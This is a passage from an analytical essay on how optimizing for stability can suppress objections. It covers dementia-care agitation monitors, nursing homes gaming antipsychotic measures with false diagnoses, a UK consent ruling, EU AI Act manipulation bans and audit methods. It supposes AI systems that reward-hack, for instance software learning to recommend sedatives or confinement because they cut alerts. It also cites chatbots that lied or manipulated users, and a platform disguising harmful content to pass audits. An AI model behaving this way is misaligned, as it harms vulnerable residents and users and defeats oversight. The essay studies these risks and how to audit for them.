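These detectors are trained to match the nurses' labels, and one that missed real agitation would score worse, so training creates no obvious incentive to keep residents quiet. The incentive appears when a hospital or care home judges the whole arrangement, including what staff do after an alert, by how little agitation it records. Badawi and colleagues hope that timely detection will reduce costs and the number of critical incidents.

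Suppose a resident is shouting because of a painful hip. Each of these responses could improve the record:

| Response to the alert | Recorded agitation | The painful hip |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the cause and treat it | Falls if staff find the cause | Gets treatment |
| Reassure or distract the resident | Falls, perhaps briefly | May go unnoticed for longer |
| Confine the resident to a bedroom | Falls if the sensors are elsewhere | Goes untreated, with new distress |
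| Give a sedative | Falls because the resident moves and shouts less | Goes untreated, with new risks |

Sedation would have an especially direct effect on the measurement. Movement was the most informative signal for one of the three patients in the Canadian pilot, and a sedated person moves less, so the wristband would register calm whether or not the person felt better.

The labels add another bias. Khan and colleagues warn that short-staffed units may miss episodes, so a model trained on nurses' notes partly learns which behavior nurses have time to notice. Most of the studies Fernandes reviewed looked for agitation and aggression. Apathy is also a symptom of dementia, but a system that detects only agitation would classify a resident who had stopped responding to anything as doing well.

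Software that recommended responses and learned from the results would have a stronger incentive. For example, it might get a point whenever an hour passed without another alert. If looking for the cause earned the point after 60 of 100 alerts and giving a sedative earned it after 85, the software would learn to recommend the sedative, even though no one had told it to prefer drugs. Its designers could subtract points for sedation, but it might then recommend confinement instead, much as the booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation stopped lying and began to discourage travel.

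*Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* is more optimistic. It presumes that hospitals and nursing homes won't use sensor information harmfully, and concludes that harm is not an issue for these systems in clinical practice. The history of antipsychotic drugs in American nursing homes gives reason to doubt this presumption.

### Antipsychotic drugs in nursing homes

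Antipsychotics treat disorders such as schizophrenia, but they also sedate. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved them for dementia and requires a warning that they raise the risk of death in older people who have it. Care facilities use them anyway to calm agitated residents.

*Drugs Are Widely Used To Sedate Dementia Patients* (Rau, 2026) describes a dispute over sedation at a senior living community in Michigan. In December 2024, the facility wanted permission to sedate Marjorie Tingley, an 85-year-old resident with dementia. Its behavior logs recorded that she had hit, kicked or elbowed aides on at least 10 days in the previous month while they were helping her dress, bathe or use the toilet. Tingley's sons resisted. The family has since sued, alleging emotional abuse and wrongful eviction, and the case is still pending. The facility has described the drugs it gave as "routine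 medication".

Aides have a strong claim not to be kicked at work. But a log of kicks can't show whether Tingley was in pain, felt ashamed or would have accepted help from someone else. An automatic detector would miss fewer kicks, but it wouldn't show these things either.

*Nursing Homes' Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, concludes that homes gave the drugs to people with dementia to manage their behavior "for the benefit of staff". It draws on reports from 40 nursing home inspections, which LeadingAge, an association of care providers, dates to 2018–2021. This use of the drugs meets the definition of steering, except that no software was involved.

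### A quality measure and a diagnosis

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, tried to curb the practice by publishing the percentage of each home's long-stay residents who receive antipsychotics. The figure has counted toward a home's star rating since 2015. It leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, for whom the drugs may be appropriate.

The exclusion lets homes improve the figure without changing anyone's treatment. Suppose 24 of a home's 100 residents take antipsychotics, so the measure is 24%. If the home takes 12 of them off the drugs, the measure falls to 12%. If it adds a false diagnosis of schizophrenia to the records of those 12 instead, they are excluded from the calculation and the measure falls to 12 ÷ 88, or about 14%. Unlike the users who left the video service, these residents still live in the home and still take the drugs.

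HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) describes one home whose reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from over 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added the diagnosis. Schizophrenia rarely appears late in life, but one medical director diagnosed it in a 77-year-old without seeing the patient. Company officials gave staff at two homes a list of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy and alcoholism, to treat as grounds for the diagnosis.

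Software had a small part in this. In some homes, the electronic record system raised an alert when a resident was taking an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis, which prompted nurses to add the diagnosis. The software was following a preset rule, not something it had learned, and people used that rule to improve a score.

The false diagnoses also kept some residents from being properly evaluated, because staff attributed their symptoms, including those of infections, to schizophrenia. Families often didn't know about the diagnosis. One court-appointed guardian, who had to report to a judge on a resident's condition the following month, had never heard of the diagnosis.

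### How common was the gaming?

The 40 inspections are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to answer this question. An earlier HHS OIG report, which covers more homes, found that the number of residents whom homes reported as having schizophrenia without a matching diagnosis in their Medicare records rose by 194% from 2015 to 2019. These unsupported reports were concentrated in some homes, including 99 where at least a fifth of residents had one in 2019.

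Michigan Medicine's *Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes*, however, presents contrary evidence from a study by Theresa Shireman of Brown University. Shireman found no increase in the trend of new excluding diagnoses among residents with dementia after CMS began its campaign against antipsychotics in 2012, or after it added the measure to the star ratings in 2015. A trade digest by Connole includes an industry reply that blames "some bad apples" and adds that audits had affected the ratings of fewer than 1% of the country's roughly 15,000 homes by March 2026.

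These findings may be compatible. A practice confined to a few homes could fail to show up in a national average, and one that spread gradually might not produce a visible change at the date of a policy. The 1% is a weak upper limit because it includes only homes that auditors examined and penalized. On balance, the evidence shows deliberate gaming in some homes. It does not show that most homes did it or that it explains most of the national decline in drug use.

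That decline was large, from 23.9% in late 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025, according to CMS's *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*. Part of it probably reflects real changes in treatment. *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration* followed residents with dementia who had started an antipsychotic and found that the rate of stopping within six months was 17–19% higher after the two policies than before. The average time on the drugs in those six months fell only from about 126 days to 121.

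Throughout 2011–2019, about 80% of long-stay residents received some psychotropic drug (one that acts on the mind), according to a summary of HHS OIG's findings by PALTmed (2022), a professional association. As antipsychotic use fell, anticonvulsant use rose. Some of the anticonvulsant prescriptions may have been justified, but a measure that covers only one class of drug can't show whether homes sedated people less or switched to other drugs.

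CMS has since made the measure harder to game. Homes used to supply the figures, from assessments that covered only the previous seven days. Since January 28, 2026, CMS has also used insurance claims to find prescriptions that the assessments missed and to check the diagnoses that exclude a resident from the measure. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) gives a national rate of 14.64% by the old method and 16.98% by the new one. The difference of 2.3 percentage points includes drugs that residents took outside the seven days, so it doesn't measure false diagnoses alone.

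The new measure has problems too. It mistakenly included some hospice patients, about 2% of the residents it counted in early 2026. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* told homes to expect corrected figures on October 28. The Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026), an advocacy group, complains that CMS withholds unadjusted data for privacy reasons whenever a category contains 1 to 10 residents. The public may not see the actual rate for a home where 10 of 50 long-stay residents take antipsychotics, for example. The group and its allies have also urged CMS not to weaken or abolish the measure. HHS OIG has recommended that CMS use its data to watch for suspicious diagnoses and that it make sure families know when a home gives these drugs, but still lists both recommendations as unimplemented.

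The drugs also remain common outside nursing homes. Rau cites an estimate that one in four Medicare patients with dementia receives a potentially inappropriate prescription for an antipsychotic or another drug that acts on the brain.

### Has an AI system in care learned to suppress objections?

None of these studies, reviews or official reports describes an AI system in care that learned to suppress residents' objections. In the documented cases, people gave the drugs and falsified the diagnoses, and in the composite case people hid the tag. Ko and Cho reviewed 18 earlier reviews and grouped the ethical concerns about AI in dementia care under headings such as human rights, dignity, fair access, technical reliability and governance. Those concerns include privacy and biased data, which are different problems from a system that learns to suppress objections.

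One reason may be that most of these systems only detect and report, so they have little opportunity to learn which responses silence people. But the research would probably have missed such an effect. Studies of agitation detectors mainly compare the software's output with staff records, and a resident who has given up calling for help would appear calm in both.

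## Who decides what counts as a disruption or an objection

Before anyone can count a care home resident's kick, a player's insult or a user's complaint, someone has to classify it. A nurse who logs a kick as agitation treats it as a symptom. If the nurse logged it as a refusal of care, the home would have to explain why staff continued the care. When an AI system's objective is stability, the label also affects what the system learns to suppress.

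### How a refusal becomes a symptom

In dementia care, "challenging behavior" means conduct such as aggression, restlessness or apathy. The term classifies residents' behavior by the difficulty it causes their carers. *"Challenging behavior" in dementia care* (Barth, 2024) examines how carers apply the term, drawing on about six months of observation at two German care homes in 2016 and interviews with eight carers.

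A quality manager commented on a written case in which Mrs. W., a resident of a dementia unit, hit and kicked a nurse during morning care. The manager accepted that Mrs. W. had shown she didn't want the care, but attributed this to her illness. The manager reasoned that nobody thinking clearly would choose to stay soiled, so staff had to clean her to prevent skin damage. That may have been right for Mrs. W., but if illness is enough reason to dismiss a refusal, staff could dismiss any refusal on a dementia unit, since every resident there is ill.

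Barth also watched two carers wash a man, called Mr. Kaiser in the study, whose bed was soaked with urine. He pinched and punched one of them, who told him they only wanted to wash him. He shouted "No!", and neither carer responded. One held his arms while the other dressed him. Afterwards, the carer he had punched called him mean. This time she believed he meant to hurt her instead of treating the blows as a symptom, but she still didn't consider that he might have a reason to refuse.

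Another view is that such behavior expresses an unmet need, and Mr. Kaiser may have been cold, in pain or ashamed. Looking for the cause is clearly better than scolding or sedating him. But a person can also just not want a wash at that hour. Staff who treat every refusal as a sign of some other need may try to make the wash more bearable without considering a later time.

| How staff interpret the "No!" | What they would do next | What a log would record |
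|---|---|---|
| A symptom | Carry on, or ask a doctor about medication | An incident caused by illness |
| Malice | Scold him and carry on | An incident caused by the resident |
| An unmet need | Look for pain, cold or embarrassment | A need that staff met or missed |
| A refusal | Come back later, or justify carrying on | A refusal that staff respected or overrode |

Medication can stop a behavior before anyone asks whether it is a disruption or an objection. Another resident, Mrs. Pete, settled in well but later became tearful and angry, insulted people and hit a carer. Staff asked a neurologist for help. Her doses of a sedating drug rose to four a day, and an antipsychotic was added later. Staff said that she suffered from her own anger and that other residents might hit her. One carer, Mona, insisted that the aim was to make Mrs. Pete well, not just quiet, but said that some colleagues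 saw extra medication as a way to get some peace.

Barth argues that such drugs also spare staff from deciding whether a resident is being violent, because the resident no longer does anything they could interpret as violence. Barth doesn't claim that every home works like this, and also takes the carers' position seriously. A home that insists every blow is a symptom leaves an injured carer with no way to say that someone wronged them.

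### What the games industry means by "disruptive"

Game companies have struggled to name the behavior they want to reduce, even though players can usually explain themselves. The Fair Play Alliance, a coalition of game companies and professionals, worked on this with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against hate. Their *Disruption and Harms in Online Gaming Framework* (2020) cites a survey in which 81% of American adults who played online games had experienced harassment.

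The two organizations rejected the term "toxic" because players use it for anything from a clever move to a serious offense, and sometimes to denigrate women and minorities. They were also wary of "civility" because it is unclear who decides what is civil. A civility rule can require players to stay calm while others racially abuse them.

They settled on "disruptive behavior" for conduct that departs from the norms a player and the community have set. "Harmful conduct" is disruptive behavior that causes significant emotional, mental or physical harm. The distinction matters because some disruption is good. Players who find a new way to play may annoy others, but they occasionally start a new genre. People who want a casual match can also disrupt a competitive one without doing anything wrong.

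Suppose a studio gets 100 reports a month: 40 about abuse, 35 about casual players in competitive matches, and 25 about an unusual tactic. It could cut reports by 60% by separating the casual players and banning the tactic, without dealing with any of the abuse.

Community norms are also a risky standard because, as Fair Play Alliance and ADL warn, unpunished abuse can become the norm and push out its targets. A player who objected to the abuse would then be departing from the community's norms. The framework's separate category of harm guards against this, provided that someone outside the dominant group can apply it. The industry wrote most of the framework for its own use, with help from civil society groups and academics.

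### Candidates for the decision

Every candidate for deciding what counts as a disruption has some stake in the answer:

| Who decides | Best argument | Conflict of interest | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Sees the whole service and is responsible for its safety | Looks better if the definition leaves out its own failures | A game studio's conduct rules |
| Front-line staff | Know the person and saw what happened | Bear the blows and the workload, and may have provoked the event | Nurses' records of agitation |
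| Other users or residents | Live with the effects | May want to be rid of someone they dislike | Player reports |
| The person affected | Knows best what they want | May excuse their own harm to others | A patient's right to refuse treatment |
| Family or an independent advocate | Can speak for someone who can't | Relatives may put safety or their own peace of mind first, and advocates may depend on the authority that pays them | Representatives under England's liberty safeguards |
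| A regulator | Can demand evidence and apply one standard | May prefer whatever is easy to count, or want to show quick results | The European Commission's cases about feeds |
| An elected or randomly chosen panel | Gives people a say in the rules they live under | Members may favor people like themselves, and the operator may choose the questions | Wikipedia's elected Arbitration Committee |

The operator has the most direct conflict of interest under a stability objective, because it can improve its results by changing the definition of a disruption. Staff often have to act before they can consult anyone else, so taking the decision away from them entirely is impractical. Other residents also have a real claim to a say, but when Mona once shouted at Mrs. Pete to take her bad mood elsewhere because "We're a community here!", Mrs. Pete was a member of that community too.

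Relatives don't always recognize an objection. In the composite case of Robert Jenkins, his daughter had agreed to the location tag that he kept refusing. An advocate with no stake in his safety record might have given his refusals more weight, but would have known him less well.

Panels are better suited to writing rules than to judging individual incidents. In 2022, Meta consulted thousands of people from 32 countries about bullying in virtual spaces, but kept the final decision. Nursing home residents in the US have a legal right to form councils, and homes must consider the councils' views. But a resident with advanced dementia may be unable to take part, and the council may include neighbors who find that resident annoying.

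It makes sense to divide the work of deciding what counts as a disruption or an objection. The operator can draft the rules with the people subject to them, and staff can apply them. Staff should record a refusal as a refusal, whatever they think caused it. Disputes should go to someone who doesn't benefit if the objection disappears.

### Reasons and appeals on platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms write their own terms, but users can contest how a platform applies them. Under Article 17, a service that removes or demotes a user's post, cuts off payments or suspends an account must generally explain why. The explanation must cover the facts, the law or rule involved, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision.

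Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide complaints. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform decides to leave it up. Under Article 21, either side can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but the body's decision isn't binding. Small companies are generally exempt from both articles.

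These rights apply when a platform restricts content as illegal or contrary to its terms. Ranking a post low because the system predicts that readers will report it may not count as such a restriction, so the author may never get an explanation. Article 27 requires platforms to publish the main criteria their recommenders use, but an author can't learn from a general description what happened to a particular post.

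An appeal also requires someone who can notice a decision, understand the reasons for it and write a complaint. Many care residents can't do this, so the law has had to decide what counts as an objection from them.

### Silence under the Cheshire West test

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people against unlawful detention. A care arrangement deprives someone of liberty when it confines them for a material period without their valid consent and the state is directly or indirectly responsible. Such an arrangement needs legal authorization, and the person must be able to challenge it in court.

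The Bournewood Hospital case showed why silence is a problem. HL, an autistic man who lacked the capacity to consent, was kept there without formal detention and did not resist. In 2004, the European Court of Human Rights found that staff completely controlled his care and movements, and that he had no adequate way to challenge this. Parliament responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards for hospitals and care homes in England and Wales. Independent professionals assess the person's capacity and best interests, and a representative can help take the case to court.

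In 2014, the UK Supreme Court ruled in Cheshire West on three people who lived in the community and lacked capacity to decide on their care. Under what the majority called the acid test, confinement means that carers supervise and control someone continuously and that the person isn't free to leave. It made no difference if the person was comfortable or didn't object because, in Lady Hale's words, "a gilded cage is still a cage". Courts and care providers also treated people without capacity as unable to give valid consent. By the time of the 2026 case, an estimated 400,000 or more people across the UK counted as deprived of liberty.

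### The 2026 ruling

Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a new code under which people without capacity could consent by expressing positive feelings about their care. The Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether this would be lawful. On June 2, 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, seven justices unanimously held that it would be, and overruled *Cheshire West*. Lord Sales and Lady Simler wrote the judgment.

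Their first main reason was that the European court had never adopted an acid test. The court considers the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions together, and no single factor is decisive. The setting and purpose can also matter, so supervision in a person's own home differs from supervision in a locked hospital. Objections matter because overruling them causes distress and may require force, whereas a person who is happy with an arrangement is unlikely to be coerced.

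Their second point was that valid consent under Article 5 is not the same as legal capacity. Someone may be unable to weigh different care plans and still know whether they are happy where they live. If they can communicate this, it can count as consent. Sales and Simler applied the test to two of the three people in the 2014 case, known as MIG and MEG, and concluded that neither had been deprived of liberty.

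The table shows how the ruling is likely to affect residents who are under continuous supervision and not free to leave:

| Resident | Under Cheshire West | Since June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Often says they like living there | Safeguards applied | Probably outside the safeguards |
| Keeps trying to leave | Safeguards applied | Safeguards probably still apply |
| Could object but says nothing | Safeguards applied | Uncertain, since mere compliance may not be enough |
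| Goes quiet after starting a sedative | Safeguards applied | Silence may carry little weight |
| Can't form any wish to leave | Safeguards applied | Probably outside, if their own condition is what keeps them there |

Silence remains the hardest case. Sales and Simler accept that someone who understands their situation and has a realistic chance to object can consent tacitly, but they say nobody should infer consent when the person's attitude is in serious doubt. Northern Ireland's draft code is stricter and requires evidence of a positive attitude, such as a resident regularly saying they like their home or seeming keen to return after a trip. The people confining the resident must be able to show this evidence at any time. The minister still has to revise the draft in light of the judgment.

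Lower courts are now working out the details of the ruling, commonly called AGNI, short for the Attorney General for Northern Ireland. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026) discusses one application of the ruling, and its *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) reports the first detailed analysis in a medical treatment case.

### Does the ruling give residents a voice?

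Supporters argue that the old test left out the wishes of the people it protected. A woman could say every day that she loved her home, and the law would still treat her as a detainee because she lacked capacity. Three charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, told the court that many people's wishes are difficult or impossible to establish. Sales and Simler replied that this did not justify ignoring the wishes of those who can express them, which would fail to respect their dignity.

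The old process also had drawbacks. Tallon (2026), in *AGNI*, writes that families whose relatives were safe and happy often found it intrusive, and that many are relieved. But Tallon warns that other people live under institutional regimes that take away simple choices and can hide abuses.

The three charities condemned the ruling in Mind's *'The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation'* (2026). Disabled people don't all agree. Buckinghamshire Disability Service, a charity run by disabled people, thought it was too early to tell whether the ruling would help or harm them, according to *AGNI summary*, a post on a mental health law forum.

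Critics mainly fear the loss of independent checks. In *The Discipline of Reasons*, Wells (2026) compares the old safeguards to habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to make the jailer justify the detention to a court. Residents who couldn't object had an assessor and a representative to demand reasons on their behalf. If a provider now classifies a resident as content, nothing triggers that process. Wells also argues that it is incoherent to find someone unable to consent to their care and then treat their contentment as consent.

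The second argument is weaker than the first, because a person can be unable to judge a complicated arrangement but able to judge whether they are miserable in it. The court was careful to separate these abilities. The argument about the loss of checks is harder to answer. The court pointed to other protections, including annual reviews of care plans, local authorities' duty to investigate suspected abuse, and the right to respect for private life. None of these automatically requires an independent assessor to ask whether a quiet resident wants to be there.

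In *AGNI*, Wildbore describes a case from Care Rights UK, the charity she runs. Valerie, a pseudonym, went into a care home for a temporary stay and found that it had become permanent. She objected and asked to go home. The home gave her anti-anxiety medication that, according to her family, left her dulled and withdrawn. She stopped asking, and an assessment then found that she was consenting and didn't need the safeguards. Her family felt that nobody had considered the medication's effect.

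If that account is complete, the assessment seems to conflict with the ruling, because the court warned that sedatives can suppress objections. The case is therefore better evidence that assessors may misapply the test than that the test is wrong. But it supports Wildbore's point about outside checks, because this kind of mistake leaves the resident without the process most likely to uncover it.

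To limit such mistakes, the Department of Health and Social Care tells staff in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) that compliance is not automatically consent. People may object by pushing staff away, refusing care or trying to leave. Assessors should also consider the person's earlier wishes and watch for sedation, fear, pressure and a reluctance to be a burden. Providers should refer doubtful cases to the local authority or the court. This works only if providers recognize the doubt, and they have less paperwork if they don't.

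Under this guidance, Mr. Kaiser's punches would count as possible objections as well as challenging behavior. An assessor would need to know that he was refusing a wash, even though that isn't the same as refusing to live in a home. A log that recorded only "aggression" would make the refusal harder to discover.

### Where contentment comes from

If contentment can now help take a person outside the safeguards, whatever produces it needs scrutiny. This is an inference from the ruling, and the case did not concern AI. But the court already accepts part of this reasoning for sedatives, because a lack of objections means less if a drug may have suppressed them. The same should apply to a companion robot that distracts someone from asking to go home, or to software that learns which responses stop residents from calling.

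Most things that make people happier with where they live, such as good food, a favorite nurse or a room with a view, are harmless and don't need to be investigated. The concern is anything that reduces objections without dealing with what the person objects to.

The court's discussion of MEG suggests how to tell the difference. She took tranquilizers, but the court noted that nobody gave them to stop her from forming a view about her home, and that they didn't seem to have done so. Software can have that effect without anyone intending it, so an assessor would have to examine the effect as well as the purpose, for instance by asking whether the person could still object and how they behaved before the system was in place.

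Monitoring data could also become evidence of consent. A home might cite a year of quiet nights to show that a resident is content. If it also judges its monitoring system by the number of disturbances, it then has two reasons to welcome silence. A stricter measure would count signs of acceptance instead of the absence of objections. Suppose a home records how a resident responds to 30 morning washes, before and after a sedative:

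| | Resists | Shows no reaction | Cooperates or seems pleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| After | 2 | 25 | 3 |

The washes have improved greatly when measured by resistance but have become worse when measured by acceptance. The draft code's requirement of a positive attitude is similar to measuring acceptance, although staff could also misread or exaggerate signs of pleasure.

### The EU's bans on manipulation

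Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans some forms of steering through two provisions. The Act isn't part of English law, so it doesn't fill the gap that critics see in the Supreme Court's ruling. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first ban, in Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it.

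The second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires that the system materially distort behavior and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm, but it doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique. It is therefore more relevant to care residents, who may know exactly what a system does and still be unable to resist it.

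The European Commission published guidelines on both bans in February 2025. Its examples of exploiting vulnerability include a toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges, a game that uses personalized, unpredictable rewards to make children play compulsively, and a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the bans mean.

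Neither ban requires an intention to cause harm, and the Commission recognizes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. A product like the simulated therapy chatbot that learned to encourage drug use in susceptible users could therefore fall within the bans. A companion app that delays users by a few minutes by making them feel guilty for saying goodbye probably would not, because the harm would be too small. But harm can accumulate, so an app that kept someone up every night this way might be banned.

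The bans are poorly suited to indirect steering in care. If software recommends sedatives because they reduce alerts, it influences staff, and the drug then changes the resident's behavior. A court might find that the system had neither deceived the staff nor exploited the resident's vulnerability in the sense the bans require. The Act's preamble also says that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, for example where the patient or a legal representative has given explicit consent.

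The first ban also requires proof of what people would have decided without the system. A regulator might be able to prove this for one purchase after one deceptive message, but proving it for a gradual change in someone's tastes would be much harder.

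## How quiet steering can be detected and audited

An investigator who suspects quiet steering usually starts with a number that the operator already records and asks why it changed. An invented care home illustrates the difficulty. Three things determine how many alerts its night monitor logs in a week:

alerts = episodes of need × chance that the resident expresses the need × chance that the monitor detects it

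An episode of need might involve pain, thirst, fear or a wish to use the toilet. In an ordinary week the residents have 200 episodes. They express 62.5% of them, by calling out or moving about, and the monitor detects 80% of what they express:

200 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 100

Some months later, the monitor logs only 60 alerts a week. Any of three changes could explain the fall:

| | Episodes of need | Expressed | Detected | Alerts |
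|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 62.5% | 80% | 100 |
| Residents need less | 120 | 62.5% | 80% | 60 |
| Residents express less | 200 | 37.5% | 80% | 60 |
| The monitor detects less | 200 | 62.5% | 48% | 60 |

A care home's log can show less need among residents for three reasons. Residents may need less, probably because care has improved. They may express less of their need, perhaps because the home's responses have taught them that calling is pointless. Or the monitor may detect less because it has a fault or someone has lowered its sensitivity. The log looks the same in all three cases, and better analysis of it won't tell them apart, so an auditor needs a measure of need that the system doesn't control.

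Suppose nurses from outside the home observe each resident on a random tenth of nights for ten weeks. They would expect to see about 200 episodes if need had not changed and about 120 if it had fallen. They could also record which episodes residents express and which of those the monitor logs. If they saw 200 episodes, of which residents expressed 75 and the monitor logged 60, the monitor would still be detecting 80% of expressed episodes, but residents would be expressing a smaller share of their episodes than before. The nurses' count would also have errors, since they could miss silent pain and their presence might encourage residents to speak up.

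The same reasoning applies to user reports on a platform:

reports counted = abusive messages seen × share that people report × share of reports that the platform counts

People outside the moderation team can estimate how much abuse members see by reading a random sample of messages. They can estimate the share of reports that the platform counts by filing test reports. Suppose members saw 2,000 abusive messages, the platform counted 80 reports, and it counted 40 of 50 test reports. Members then reported about 80 ÷ (2,000 × 0.8) = 5% of the abuse they saw. If they reported 10% a year ago, a larger share of the abuse now goes unreported.

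### An audit in six steps

An audit can begin with the objective and the signals used in training. Besides the formula that ranks posts or triggers alerts, the auditor needs to know how engineers choose which version of a model to keep, what targets managers have to meet and what the supplier is rewarded for under its contract. Any of these can select for steering even when the formula doesn't. Hardt and colleagues point out that an investigator can measure how much a firm changes people's behavior without knowing what the firm is optimizing or whether it succeeds. But an auditor who doesn't know the objective can't tell whether the firm gains from the change.

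Second, the auditor lists everyone the system affects and every way they can object, such as leaving, complaining, refusing, switching the system off or asking a relative to step in. The auditor then notes which of these make the operator's results look worse. The operator's count of those objections is poor evidence, so the auditor should try those options directly, for example by pressing the off button or filing a complaint.

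Third, the operator keeps a randomly chosen group outside the system long enough for slow effects to appear. If complaints fall by 40% among people who use the system and by 35% among those who don't, most of the fall has some other cause. The auditor has to keep following people who leave, or the comparison will cover only those who were content to stay. On a social network, the group outside the system still reads posts by people inside it, which can hide part of the effect. Randomly assigning whole communities instead of individuals reduces this problem.

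An auditor who can't run an experiment can sometimes find a natural one. Hardt and colleagues propose comparing content that a platform scores almost equally but displays in different positions. If two videos have nearly the same score, one still has to go above the other, so comparing many such pairs shows how much position alone affects what people watch. This method measures immediate effects on behavior but doesn't measure lasting changes in taste.

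The fourth step is to withdraw the system and compare users' behavior afterwards, as Google did in its advertising tests to find out what users had learned. Even if the difference disappears at once, the system may have been suppressing complaints while it was running, so the auditor needs measurements from before and after the withdrawal.

Fifth, someone other than the operator measures what people want, without using the clicks or ratings that the system is trying to raise. People could choose from a list that the system hasn't ranked, or say whether they like how their habits have changed. The auditor should ask both groups before and after, in the same words, because the wording can influence the answers.

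Some auditing can happen before release, by forecasting how far a new recommender would move users from their natural preference shifts, as in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The forecast has to cover sequences of recommendations that no user has seen yet, so it is more credible if the training logs come from many different recommenders. A company that has run only one kind of feed has the least suitable data for predicting the effects of another kind.

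Finally, the auditor looks for effects concentrated in the people least able to complain. Suppose 1,000 residents in a chain of homes each call for help ten times a week, and 50 of them can't explain what they want. If those 50 start calling only four times a week, their calls fall by 60%, but total calls fall from 10,000 to 9,700, a 3% drop that a manager might not notice. The auditor should choose which groups to examine before looking at the results, because a search through enough groups will find a large change in one of them by chance. A random sample may also include too few of these people, so the auditor should deliberately include more of them.

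### What care rules out

Several of these steps would be dangerous or unethical in a care home. A home can't withhold a monitor from some residents for a year if there is good reason to think that it finds people who have fallen. Nor can it simply switch the monitor off if it has cut the number of night staff in the meantime. The table lists possible substitutes:

| Step | Obstacle in care | What could replace it |
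|---|---|---|
| Read the objective | The supplier may call it a trade secret, and managers' targets may be unwritten | Disclosure as a condition of purchase, and interviews with managers |
| List who can object | Some residents can't speak or reach a button | A record of physical refusals, and an advocate who can object for them |
| Keep a group outside | Withholding a useful system may harm people | Staggered introduction |
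| Withdraw the system | Residents may have no other protection at night | Extra rounds by staff on random nights while the system stays on |
| Measure preferences | Some residents can't answer questions | Unannounced observation of what they accept and resist |
| Look for concentrated effects | Each home has few residents of any one kind | Pooled results from many homes, and individual review of residents who go quiet |

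In a staggered introduction, every home gets the system, but in random order. Suppose a supplier can equip only three of twelve homes every three months. Drawing lots for the order deprives nobody, since most of the homes would have to wait anyway, and the waiting homes can be compared with those that have the system. Observers must be able to measure the outcome in both groups, so they could count episodes of untreated pain but not alerts, because a home without monitors has none. If these episodes fell from 20 to 12 a week in the equipped homes and from 20 to 17 in the waiting ones, the estimated effect of the system would be a reduction of five a week, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the equipped homes alone would give eight.

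This design allows a comparison only until the last home has the system, and residents may take longer than that to learn that calling is useless. It also covers only twelve homes, so a change of manager at one of them could distort the result.

In unannounced observation, only the dates are secret, so residents or their representatives can agree in advance to visits at unspecified times. An observer who finds someone in pain has to get help. This ends the measurement for that episode, but the record of how long the person had already waited is still valid. Staff may become more attentive once they know someone is watching, so the early part of each visit is likely to be the most informative.

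### How audits are gamed

An operator that knows how an audit works can improve the result without improving the service. Some nursing homes lowered their reported antipsychotic rate by adding false schizophrenia diagnoses, which excluded those residents from the count. A platform could recognize test accounts and show them a milder feed, behave better while auditors collect data, or negotiate a narrower definition of harm.

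Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, analyze one such tactic mathematically. In their model, an auditor wants to limit how much harmful material a recommender shows to a protected group, such as children. The auditor publishes the rules beforehand, including which changes to a post leave its meaning intact and how software will score each version of it, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. The platform's result is

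audit score = Σ (share of recommendations that go to version *v* × score of version *v*)

The platform passes the audit if the result is within a set limit. It knows the rules and chooses whatever mix of posts brings it the most engagement. It can't falsify the data, but it can choose which version of a post to show, with a different thumbnail, caption, paraphrase, translation or summary. The same harmful video might score 0.95 with one caption and 0.15 with another.

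One invented catalog contains four harmless items and three harmful ones, and each harmful item has an obvious and a disguised version. With an audit limit of 0.20, the platform passes with a score of 0.15 even though it shows only disguised harmful items.

Their remedy, the semantic envelope, gives every version of a post the highest score that any version of it receives. The disguised video then scores 0.95 too, so disguising it gains nothing. Under the same limit, the platform can make only 7.4% of its recommendations harmful, and its engagement falls from 0.82 to 0.67 on the model's scale. Averaging the versions' scores would also remove the benefit of switching between them, but would let harmful material reach 14.6% of recommendations. Burnat and Davidson prove that the envelope is the most lenient rule that treats all versions of a post alike and never lowers any version's original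 score.

They also prove a guarantee that holds whatever the platform decides to show:

harmful share ≤ (audit score ÷ α) + η

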